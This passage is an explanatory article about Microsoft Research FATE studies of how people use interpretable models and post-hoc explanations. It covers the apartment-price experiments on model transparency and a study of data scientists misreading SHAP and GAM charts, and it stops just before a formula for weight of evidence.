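# Microsoft Research FATE studies of how people use explanations of machine learning models

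## Deciding who needs to understand a system, and why

Machine learning models use patterns in past data to make predictions, and many are too complicated for anyone to follow by reading them. Interpretability researchers either build models that are simple enough for people to read or produce explanations of models that aren't. Often the researchers who proposed a technique also judged whether it was easy to understand. In a series of studies, Microsoft Research instead gave models and explanations to people who might use them, and measured what those people did.

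The work centres on FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI), a group in Microsoft's New York City lab. Its members study the effects of AI on society and, according to Microsoft Research's page *FATE*, draw on fields such as sociology, anthropology, law and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. Two members, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, wrote or co-wrote all three of the works that set the direction. Vaughan started out in machine learning and algorithmic economics and, according to her Microsoft page, *Jenn Wortman Vaughan*, now often runs experiments with human subjects. Wallach also leads a neighbouring team, the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, which she founded in 2022 to measure the risks and capabilities of AI systems.

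Their co-authors mostly came from outside FATE. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and Jake Hofman, who joined them for a set of experiments on apartment prices, all worked at Microsoft Research, which lists Goldstein and Hofman under computational social science. Harmanpreet Kaur, who led a study of data scientists, was at the University of Michigan. Her other co-authors, Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins and Rich Caruana, were at Microsoft Research and also wrote InterpretML, a software package for building readable models, so people who make such tools took part in testing them.

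### Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

The third work, Vaughan and Wallach's book chapter *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* (2021), sets out the reasoning behind the other two. It sorts most existing techniques into two approaches. An invented case shows how they differ. A bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant with a low income and two missed payments in the past year will fail to repay a loan.

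The bank could use a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. A point system might add two points for each missed payment and one for a low income, and refuse anyone with four or more. The applicant scores five, and a loan officer can check that in her head. A generalized additive model (GAM) allows more complicated patterns. It has one function per feature (a feature is a single input, such as income) and adds up the results:

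g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

In this equation, y is the prediction, each x is a feature, β₀ is a constant, and g is a fixed rescaling for predictions such as probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the example of disease risk, where blood pressure and body mass index each contribute a score and the total gives the risk. Because each function depends on a single feature, anyone can plot it as a curve and see, for example, that risk climbs steeply below a certain income and is flat above it.

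Alternatively, the bank could keep a complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model makes a prediction. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near a single case. For this applicant, it might show that one more missed payment would raise the predicted risk by eight percentage points, while a slightly higher income would change it little.

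SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses Shapley values from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk on average and a 30% risk for one applicant. If income enters the calculation first, it raises the prediction from 10% to 14%, and missed payments then raise it to 30%. In the opposite order, missed payments raise it to 20% and income adds the last 10 points. Averaging over both orders gives income (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 points and missed payments (16 + 10) / 2 = 13 points, which add up to the 20-point gap.

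A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different decision. For example, the bank would have made the loan if the applicant had missed one payment instead of two.

Vaughan and Wallach are wary of post-hoc explanations. Most explain one prediction at a time and leave the model's overall behaviour unclear. Some methods give quite different explanations for similar cases with similar predictions. The explanations also may not reflect what the model really did, which makes them closer to justifications than to causal accounts. A point system or a GAM doesn't have this problem, because people see the model itself.

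### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Vaughan and Wallach dispute that complex models generally predict better than simple ones, which is the usual reason for accepting post-hoc explanations. They cite evidence that simple models are nearly as accurate on many tasks, including some in criminal justice and healthcare, so choosing a simple model may not sacrifice accuracy.

For tabular data (one row per case and one column per feature), newer evidence mostly suggests that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets, over 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

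The claim is weaker where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, because a plain GAM can't represent such interactions. On bike-sharing records with strong interactions, Koike measured a typical error of about 100 for a GAM with one curve per feature and about 49 for a version that could also use pairs of features. But the 13 features form 78 possible pairs, and each pair needs a surface rather than a curve. Koike adds that the fitted shapes are often too jagged for a practitioner to check against what is already known about the subject.

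GAMs also do not win when the aim is the best possible score. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranked 16 models, including the Explainable Boosting Machine, a GAM-type model that InterpretML provides, on 51 tabular datasets. With tuning and with several versions of each model combined, neural networks and boosted decision trees took the top four places. Models pretrained for tabular data did best on small datasets, where GAMs had looked particularly strong, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). However, the ranking is based on how often one model beats another, regardless of the margin, so a GAM could lose regularly and still be "nearly as accurate" in Vaughan and Wallach's sense.

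All these comparisons measure accuracy carefully but mostly assume readability. Kruschel and colleagues inspected the models' plots themselves. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. They used structural proxies for interpretability, such as the size of a decision tree, because human judgments are hard to compare at that scale. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), an early and influential paper on GAMs, argues that users can easily interpret these models because they contain no interactions. That is plausible, but it is inferred from the models' form, and Vaughan and Wallach's main criticism of their field is that it seldom tests such inferences on people.

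### Starting from a person and a goal

Their alternative begins with a definition. They take over a division of transparency into three parts from an expert group that advised the European Commission. Traceability means that developers document their goals, design choices and assumptions. Communication means that they are open about where they use machine learning and what its limits are. Intelligibility means that stakeholders can understand and monitor a system's behaviour "to the extent necessary to achieve their goals". (A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, regulates or is affected by the system. Many authors say "interpretability" or "explainability" for much the same thing.)

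A company can achieve traceability and communication by recording and publishing information, even if no reader understands it. But intelligibility depends on what particular people are able to do, so nobody can certify a model as intelligible by inspecting the model alone. The same model may be intelligible to its developer and opaque to a person turned down because of its output.

Vaughan and Wallach's recommendations amount to a five-step procedure: naming the stakeholder and the goal, choosing a technique that suits the goal, finding out how the stakeholder already pictures the system, stating a falsifiable hypothesis, and testing it on people of that kind. Three of their cases show how much depends on the choice of stakeholder.

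In the 1990s, researchers tried many kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them. One model consisted of rules that a person could read, and one of those rules gave patients with asthma a lower predicted risk of death. This puzzled the researchers until they realised that hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where excellent treatment gave them good outcomes, and the model had learned from those outcomes. If hospitals had used the model to decide admissions, they could have sent some of the most endangered patients home. The stakeholders here were the model's developers, and their goal was to find bugs. They could see this one because the rules were legible, but they needed knowledge of hospital practice to recognise it as a bug.

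A teacher evaluation system raised a different need. It gave one teacher sharply different scores from one year to the next, and neither the teacher nor the school's administrators could tell why. The system used only students' test scores. Vaughan and Wallach argue that an explanation listing the most important features would have shown this, and that the administrators could then have trusted the system less. On this view, an explanation can succeed by lowering trust. However, nobody tested this by giving those administrators an explanation.

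A counterfactual explanation is useful to a refused loan applicant because it identifies a change that would alter the decision. It is much less useful to a data scientist debugging the same model, who needs to know how it treats thousands of applicants. US law also requires lenders to explain credit decisions, so the industry relies mainly on models simple enough to understand directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues likewise argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) that regulators, data scientists and managers may each need a different approach.

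### What the person already believes

People who receive an explanation already have their own ideas about the system, which psychologists and HCI researchers call a mental model. Vaughan and Wallach borrow the terms "structural" and "functional" for two kinds of mental model. Someone with a structural model knows what goes on inside the system, while someone with a functional model can operate it but may not know why it does what it does. For example, a mechanic has a structural model of a car's brakes, while most drivers have a functional one.

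The distinction applies to explanation tools as well as to the models they explain. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues found that few data scientists could accurately describe the charts these tools produced. Vaughan and Wallach conclude that these experts had, at best, functional mental models of the tools. Whether a functional mental model is enough presumably depends on the task. Someone looking for a fault in a machine learning model may well make mistakes if they don't know what a SHAP value is measured against.

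Earlier studies had found that some users thought explanations a waste of time, that some came to rely on the system too much or too little, and that explanations could do harm when the system was uncertain. Vaughan and Wallach suggest that interactive explanations, which people can question and explore, might help them form better mental models. Their evidence for this is thin. In one study they cite, an interactive slider made people more satisfied with a system's output, but those people may not have understood the system any better.

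### Stating a hypothesis and testing it

The claim that an explanation "makes the model intelligible" is too vague to test. For the loan applicant, a testable version might be that people who see a counterfactual are more likely than people who see a SHAP chart to name a change that would get the loan approved. Vaughan and Wallach insist on testable claims because sensible intuitions are sometimes wrong. In the apartment-price experiments, showing people the inside of a model made them worse at catching its large mistakes.

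Social scientists have learned a good deal about which explanations people find useful. For instance, people like contrastive explanations, which give the reason for one diagnosis rather than another. Vaughan and Wallach think designers should use these findings but still test the resulting explanations, since an explanation with all the right properties may not help a particular person with a particular task.

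Such tests are hard to run. Researchers have to separate the effect of the model from the effects of the explanation and the screen that displays it, and the task has to be realistic without wearing people out. Doctors and data scientists are harder to study than the general public. Few machine learning researchers have training in any of this, while human-computer interaction researchers have run interviews, field studies and experiments for decades. Vaughan and Wallach therefore want the two communities to work on intelligibility together, and object to treating it as a subfield of machine learning. In one project they cite as an example, researchers first found out what data scientists needed, then built a visualisation tool for generalised additive models and had data scientists assess it.

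### Datasets, metrics and errors

The fault in the pneumonia model came from its data. Vaughan and Wallach argue that for many stakeholders the model is the wrong thing to explain. They and their colleagues had proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, modelled on those for electronic components, that records why and how the data was collected, what it contains, how it was processed, and what uses it suits. A datasheet that described how hospitals treated asthmatics might have exposed the problem before anyone trained a model.

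A doctor or judge deciding how far to trust a model also needs to understand its accuracy on test data. Experiments by Vaughan, Wallach and a collaborator showed that both the accuracy people are told and the accuracy they observe affect their trust. Average accuracy can hide where a model makes its errors. Researchers who used an error analysis tool on a commercial gender classifier found especially high error rates for pictures of women with short hair who wore no make-up and weren't smiling. A customer deciding whether to buy that classifier would learn more from these error rates than from an explanation of any single prediction.

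### What the chapter leaves open

Vaughan and Wallach say they offer more questions than answers. They explain why the choice of technique should depend on the stakeholder's goal, but apart from a few cases like the loan applicant, they can't say which technique serves which goal, because so few studies had looked. This is the largest gap in their procedure. They also don't know which people need a structural mental model and which need only a functional one. They helped invent datasheets, and they acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how well these work for the people who write and read them.

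Because the definition makes intelligibility relative to goals, designers need some way to choose when goals conflict, and the chapter gives no rule for that. For example, an explanation that helps people decide faster may not help them decide well. Fairness complicates the choice further. Vaughan and Wallach note that people often justify intelligibility as a way to uncover unfair treatment, yet they found less research on this than they expected. They also cite a theoretical result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a model's simplicity can conflict with its fairness.

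## Testing a model's presentation in a controlled experiment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first posted their apartment-price experiments in 2018 and published the final version in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They assumed that researchers can't measure interpretability directly, so they varied things that might affect it, such as the number of features and whether the coefficients were visible, and observed what people did. They separately measured whether people could predict the model's output, whether they followed it when that would help them, and whether they noticed when it was badly wrong, because a change might help with one of these and hurt another.

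### One set of predictions, four presentations

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The experiment varied two factors in a 2×2 design. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight (adding bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances to the subway and a school), and participants either saw its coefficients (a clear model) or didn't (a black box). A fifth group had no model, to show whether having one helped.

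Normally, a two-feature model and an eight-feature model would predict different prices, so any difference between the groups could come from the prices instead of the presentation. To prevent this, the researchers fitted the two-feature model first, copied its intercept and coefficients into the eight-feature model, and fitted only the other six coefficients. Each model explained 82% of the variance in prices. The researchers then rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and picked ordinary apartments for which the rounded predictions matched. Everyone who was given a model therefore saw the same predicted price for the same ordinary apartment.

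Everyone also saw all eight features of each apartment, even if their model used only two of them, so they could have relevant information that the model didn't use. Psychologists call this the "broken leg problem". A model may be very good at predicting whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but you should ignore its prediction if you know that the person has just broken a leg.

In a training phase, participants saw ten apartments with the model's predictions, estimated each price, and learned the real one. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. Two of the twelve had unusual layouts, and these always came last because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

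### Simulation error, deviation and weight of advice

The two-feature model was:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One test apartment had one bathroom and 925 square feet, so the model predicted 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000, which participants saw as $1.0 million. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million and then, after seeing its prediction, estimates that the apartment sold for $0.9 million. If m is the model's prediction, u_m the participant's guess at it, and u_a the participant's own estimate of the price, then:

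- simulation error = |m − u_m| = |1.0 − 1.2| = $0.2 million
- deviation = |m − u_a| = |1.0 − 0.9| = $0.1 million

Deviation can't distinguish a person who moved a long way towards the model from one who agreed with it all along. Weight of advice can, because it also uses the estimate a person made before seeing the prediction. If u₁ is that first estimate and u₂ the final one:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

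If the model predicts $1 million, someone who changes their estimate from $0.8 million to $0.95 million has a weight of advice of 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75, because they closed three quarters of the gap. A weight of 1 means adopting the model's prediction, and 0 means ignoring it. The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the prediction.

For ordinary apartments, participants did better by staying close to the model's prediction, because the model was more accurate than they were. For the unusual apartments, the researchers took a large deviation from the prediction to mean that the participant had noticed the model's mistake.

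### Why three bathrooms broke the model

The most important test apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at 3 × 350,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. It would have priced the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the apartment's size. That works fairly well when extra bathrooms come with extra bedrooms, but in a small one-bedroom apartment they mostly take up living space.

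The researchers invented this apartment because their data contained no suitable case on which both models made the same large mistake. It therefore has no true price, and the claim that $1.5 million is too high is a judgment. The other unusual apartment suggests that this judgment is sound. It was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000, but it sold for $649,000.

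### What the four experiments found

The researchers recruited 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They preregistered each experiment by publicly recording their hypotheses before running it. In the results below, t and F measure the size of a difference relative to the noise in the data, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the presentation had no effect.

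| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Correcting the 726-square-foot apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,250 | | Worse with a clear model (p = 0.003) |
| Ordinary US prices | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse with a clear model (p < 0.001) |
| Weight of advice | 1,000 | Own estimates came before the model | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
| Warning | 800 | No guessing at the model's prediction; half saw a warning | Worse with a clear model when there was no warning (p < 0.001); no significant difference with one (p = 0.996) |

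In the original experiment, people shown the clear two-feature model were by far the best at predicting their model's output. Their average simulation error was $132,000, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). People shown the clear eight-feature model had the largest error, larger even than that of people who saw no coefficients.

Being able to predict the model didn't make people follow its predictions more closely. The researchers had expected people with the clear two-feature model to stay closer to its predictions on ordinary apartments than people with the eight-feature black box. Instead, the average deviation was $155,000 with the clear model and $151,000 with the black box (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). The sample size was chosen to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so the experiment could have missed a much smaller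 effect, but the observed difference was only about $4,000 and in the opposite direction from the one expected.

Having any of the models helped people estimate the prices of ordinary apartments. People with a model were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, and people without one by $331,000. Those with a model would have done even better by copying its predictions.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people with clear models stayed closer to the inflated price (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The researchers had expected clear models to help, but had preregistered only that the groups would differ. On the real two-bathroom apartment, deviations didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people with clear models made larger errors relative to the actual sale price (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). People without a model made the smallest errors. This evidence is useful because it doesn't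 depend on an invented apartment.

To check whether Manhattan prices had confused people, the researchers repeated the experiment with all prices divided by ten, to match ordinary US prices. This time they predicted in advance that clear models would do harm. People with the clear two-feature model again had the lowest simulation error (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001) and again followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature black box (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626). People with clear models again corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). The replication resolves the concern about prices, but it provides little evidence about other settings because the same team ran it with the same apartments on the same online marketplace. The simulation result has some outside support. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite experiments by Isaac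 Lage and colleagues, who also found that a model's size affects how well people can predict its output.

For the weight-of-advice experiment, the researchers collected estimates for all twelve apartments before they introduced the model, because of a problem they had seen in a pilot. When pilot participants estimated and then saw the model one apartment at a time, those with the clear two-feature model began making first estimates close to predictions they hadn't seen yet, presumably because they had learned the coefficients. In the full experiment, average weight of advice was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box, which was not a significant difference (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). Labelling the black box a "human expert" didn't matter either. The harm from clear models also disappeared, as people with clear and black-box models corrected the three-bathroom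 apartment about equally (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847).

The finding that people don't follow clear models more closely comes from the main test, which changed both transparency and the number of features by comparing a clear model with two features to a black box with eight. The appendix also reports tests of transparency alone. In the original experiment, people with clear models deviated slightly more from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). In the weight-of-advice experiment, they deviated slightly less (p = 0.041) and gave the model more weight (F = 10.47, p = 0.001). Transparency may well affect how closely people follow a model, but the direction of the effect differed between the two experiments.

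### Information overload or anchoring

The researchers had two ideas about why the harm appeared in two experiments and then disappeared. One was that the coefficients on the screen overloaded people with information, so those with clear models were less likely to notice the odd layout. In the weight-of-advice experiment, everyone had already looked at each apartment before the model appeared.

The other was anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen or given. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those with the clear two-feature model tended to guess accurately, so their anchor was near $1.5 million. Those with a black box apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and guessed lower. In the weight-of-advice experiment, the number on the screen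 was the person's own earlier estimate, which the model couldn't have influenced.

To separate these ideas, the researchers ran another experiment without the guessing step. They used only the two-feature model and added a second unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million. Half the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The average estimates were:

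| Apartment | Warning | Clear model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | No | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet | Yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | No | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet | Yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated price for both the larger apartment (t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001) and the smaller one (t(395) = −3.51, p < 0.001). Nobody in this experiment had guessed the model's prediction, so anchoring on such a guess can't fully explain the effect, though it may have added to the harm in the earlier experiments.

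With a warning, the differences between clear and black-box models were no longer significant (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as support for information overload, but they don't report testing whether the gap between clear and black-box models differed with and without the warning. That interaction test is needed to show that the warning changed the effect of transparency, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is about the same size in both.

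The reported averages and t-statistics allow a rough estimate of the warning's effect. For the 726-square-foot apartment, the gap shrank from $110,000 to zero, a change of about 2.5 standard errors, which would normally count as significant. For the 350-square-foot apartment, it shrank from $110,000 to $50,000, or about 1.4 standard errors, which wouldn't. So the warning probably reduced the harm for the larger apartment, but its effect for the smaller one is unclear. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could run the exact test.

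Even a clear interaction wouldn't establish that overload was the cause, because a warning that an apartment is unusual should help people regardless of why they missed the problem. They might have missed it, for instance, because seeing the arithmetic made the price look justified. The original experiment offers slight evidence for this. People said they were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the difference wasn't significant in the replication.

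As further evidence of information overload, the researchers point out that people with the clear eight-feature model, who had the most to look at, were the worst at simulating the model and made slightly worse estimates on ordinary apartments. This is weaker support than it seems, because by overload they mean a crowded display that draws attention away from important details, not strain on working memory, and a sum with eight terms is harder to do in one's head on any display. If crowding caused people to miss the model's mistakes, eight coefficients should also have done more harm than two on the three-bathroom apartment. In the original experiment, neither the number of features (F(1, 994) = 1.13, p = 0.288) nor its interaction with transparency (p = 0.069) had a significant effect there. Overload is a reasonable guess, but eye tracking or interviews would test it more directly.

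### Did participants make bad decisions?

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise the more general objection that researchers can call people's decisions biased or flawed only if they gave those people enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know how the evidence relates to the truth and the scoring rule, which sets the reward for each answer.

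The scoring rule can change how far a person's answer deviates from a model's prediction, even if the person's belief stays the same. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that an apartment sold for $0.8 million and a 40% chance that it sold for $1.5 million. If the penalty is the size of the error, their best answer is $0.8 million. If the penalty is the square of the error, their best answer is the average, $1.08 million. If the model predicts $1.5 million, the deviation is $0.7 million under the first rule and $0.42 million under the second.

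Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI. Only ten gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. The apartment study is among the ten, but only some of its conditions qualified. Hullman and colleagues also note that the apartment study paid everyone a flat fee, however careful their answers were, and then judged the answers by a different rule.

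None of the ten apartments in the training phase had three bathrooms. Two had two bathrooms, and they sold for $470,000 and $260,000 more than the two-feature model predicted. Participants who relied only on the training might reasonably have concluded that the model priced extra bathrooms too low. They needed outside knowledge about apartments to see that it priced the three-bathroom apartment too high, and the researchers were partly testing whether they had that knowledge.

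This criticism weakens the claim that people with clear models should have known better, but not the comparison between groups. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show a causal effect even if the decision problem is poorly defined. Everyone in the original experiment had the same training apartments and the same fee, so neither can explain why people with clear models stayed closer to the inflated price.

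Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring how much an explanation could improve decisions as well as how much it does. They would estimate the best performance anyone could achieve with the explanation, how much of the possible improvement people don't already achieve unaided, and the actual effect of giving them the explanation. The apartment experiments measure only the actual effect. For ordinary apartments, the possible improvement may have been small because participants could already see the model's prediction and all eight features. That could explain why the coefficients did little for them.

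### Limits, design advice and the case for clear models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied laypeople using linear regression to price apartments, and they say that results might differ for experts, other models or other fields. Details of their models may also have affected the results. Participants may have found bathrooms and floor area an odd pair of features to rely on, and the eight-feature model's negative coefficient for total rooms could have looked like a mistake. The sessions were short, and the researchers did not record how participants reasoned. A participant who lowered the price of the three-bathroom apartment may not have understood why the model had set it so high.

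The researchers suggest that software could warn people about unusual cases, using a second model to detect them, ask for a person's own estimate before showing the prediction, and hide the coefficients until someone asks for them. The warning has the most direct support, but in the experiment the researchers knew which apartments were unusual. A real detector would miss some cases and raise false alarms about others, and people might learn to ignore it. Asking for estimates first fits the weight-of-advice results, although no experiment directly compared asking before and after showing the prediction. Nobody in these experiments could choose to reveal hidden coefficients.

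Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues still see uses for clear models. Courts and policymakers may need to check that a model doesn't use race or a proxy for it. Some people need to predict what a model will do, and the clear two-feature model was easily the best for that. People may also be more willing to use a simple model, which would improve their estimates if they would otherwise use none. Clear models are also easier to debug. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model gave bathrooms too much weight. Their participants saw the same coefficients, but they were trying to price an apartment, not find faults in the model.

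## Observing data scientists as they use interpretability tools

Tools such as SHAP and InterpretML are meant to help data scientists find faults in models. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues examined whether they do. They interviewed data scientists about problems in their everyday work, then planted those problems in a dataset and watched other data scientists look for them. Finally, they surveyed a larger group to check what they had observed.

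### Faults from everyday work

Interviews with six data scientists at a large technology company revealed six common problems. Five concerned data, and the sixth was the difficulty of improving a model after seeing only a few of its errors. The researchers acknowledge that six people can't supply a complete list, but the later steps could use problems that practitioners had faced.

For the observed sessions, the researchers altered data from the 1994 US census and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They gave each of eleven data scientists a notebook (a document that combines code with its output) containing the data, a model and one tool. Six people used InterpretML's GAM and five used SHAP. Everyone had a printed tutorial and answered ten questions, six of which related to the problems from the interviews.

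| Problem | How it appeared in the session | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age changed to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Data going out of date | Question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded both as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into wide ranges | 3 of 11 |
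| Too few errors to learn from | Request for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet on a seven-point scale they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

The average of 2.5 probably overstates how well the participants did. People can doubt that a 1994 model suits the present without seeing a chart, and the question about 20 errors mainly tested whether they would admit that 20 was too few. The other four problems were faults in the features themselves, and participants caught those 11 times out of a possible 44.

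### A spike at age 38

Data scientists often fill gaps in a column with the column's average. This can mislead a model if the gaps are more common among people with a particular outcome. Kaur and colleagues imitated an extreme case by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data.

As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 high earners, including 350 of the 1,000 people who are really 38. The replacement adds about 1,000 high earners to that age, so 1,350 of the 2,000 people now listed as 38 are high earners. Their share rises from 35% to 68%, while the share among 37-year-olds hardly changes. A model trained on this data will predict high incomes at 38, and a bank that used it would overrate applicants of that age.

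Only four people questioned the spike, although the tools plotted it and the researchers asked directly about the relationship between age and income. One of the others compared averages with a statistical test, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and reported complete confidence. But the test used the same altered data, so the agreement did not show that the data were sound. As with the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, the explanation could accurately describe a model that was wrong about the world. A person had to ask why 38-year-olds would earn so much more than 37-year-olds to catch the fault.

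### Misuse and disuse

Kaur and colleagues borrow two terms from research on automation, "misuse" for relying on a tool too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. Most participants misused the tools. One, looking at the spike in the GAM's age curve, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Some of this trust came from the charts, which were unlike any that a few participants had seen before, and some from the tools' reputation. One participant didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) later argued that designers should pay more attention to the person receiving an explanation, including their identity and social context.

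By contrast, two participants doubted the tools. One had expected the GAM tool to provide an interpretation and said, "This is not an explanation system. It's a visualization." The other stopped trusting SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its values. Calling this disuse implies that they should have relied on the tools more, which is debatable in the second case, since setting aside values you don't understand is arguably safer than relying on them.

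### Explanations with the wrong labels

Eleven people, all from one company, are too few for percentages to be meaningful. The survey covered 197 data scientists recruited through company mailing lists and social media. It used the same data, models and tools, but showed people prepared output instead of letting them explore.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GAMs or SHAP, and to normal or manipulated explanations. For the manipulated explanations, they rearranged the feature names on the charts for the whole model and for single predictions, so that the least important features appeared most important. For example, if marital status mattered most and native country least, the longest bar would be labeled "native country". Participants who studied the charts should have found them odd, while those who were merely impressed by having charts should have reacted as they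 would to normal ones.

People who saw manipulated charts were less confident that the model was reasonable (F(1, 101) = 25.05, p < 0.001), so they weren't ignoring what the charts showed. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they didn't voice significantly more suspicions or rate the model as less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model's readiness above the midpoint of the scale.

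An absurd chart can mean that either the model or the chart itself is faulty. These participants seem to have doubted the model and believed the chart, which fits the misuse in the observed sessions. It is less clear why their doubts didn't make them more reluctant to deploy the model. Written answers suggest that many relied on intuition or the model's performance figures, and some made up stories to fit the charts. One person who saw manipulated SHAP charts explained why education, marriage and race would all predict a high income, and concluded that this made sense. With about 100 people seeing each kind of chart, the survey would usually have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but it could have missed a smaller fall in willingness to deploy.

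People using GAMs read the charts more accurately than people using SHAP, felt more confident that they understood them, and reported less mental effort. Those who saw manipulated GAM charts were also more sceptical of the model than those who saw manipulated SHAP charts. Kaur and colleagues count this in favour of GAMs, which came from the researchers' own package, but the two tools were explaining different models. Calculating SHAP values for a GAM would have taken too much computing, so the researchers applied SHAP to a set of boosted decision trees instead. The two models were almost equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904), but they may have learned different patterns, and the packages draw their charts differently, so the comparison can't show that GAMs as a method are easier to understand.

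Even a chart that people read correctly can mislead them. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared several algorithms for fitting GAMs and found that different algorithms could lead to different conclusions about whether the same data contained racial bias.

### What the scores on the charts mean

The survey also asked people to describe the axes of the charts. In each kind of chart, one axis carried a score for how much a feature contributed to the prediction. Hardly anyone could explain it:

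| Chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| Single feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43% | 47.6% |
| Whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48% |

Many participants thought the scores were the model's predictions or the person's actual income category. Both tools measure contributions to this kind of prediction in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A contribution of 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but a probability of 5% only to about 10%. Bars of equal length can therefore represent very different changes in probability.

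Writing a definition is a demanding test, and a person can see which bar is longest without knowing its units. Kaur and colleagues admit that they found it hard to tell whether people understood the scores deeply or only grasped the charts in general. People's confidence also had some basis, since those who felt surer that they understood the charts did better on multiple-choice questions about them (r = 0.49).

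### Explanations as weights of evidence

Some of the same researchers then tried to design a better explanation. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) draws five principles from philosophers' and social scientists' accounts of how people explain things to one another. An explanation should be contrastive, and it should be exhaustive, ruling out every alternative. For example, a cough alone can't explain a diagnosis of pneumonia, because other diseases cause coughs too. An explanation should also be modular, made up of simple steps, and use quantities that people easily understand. It should be parsimonious, leaving out minor facts.

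To meet these principles, they turned to weight of evidence, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good popularised. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e:

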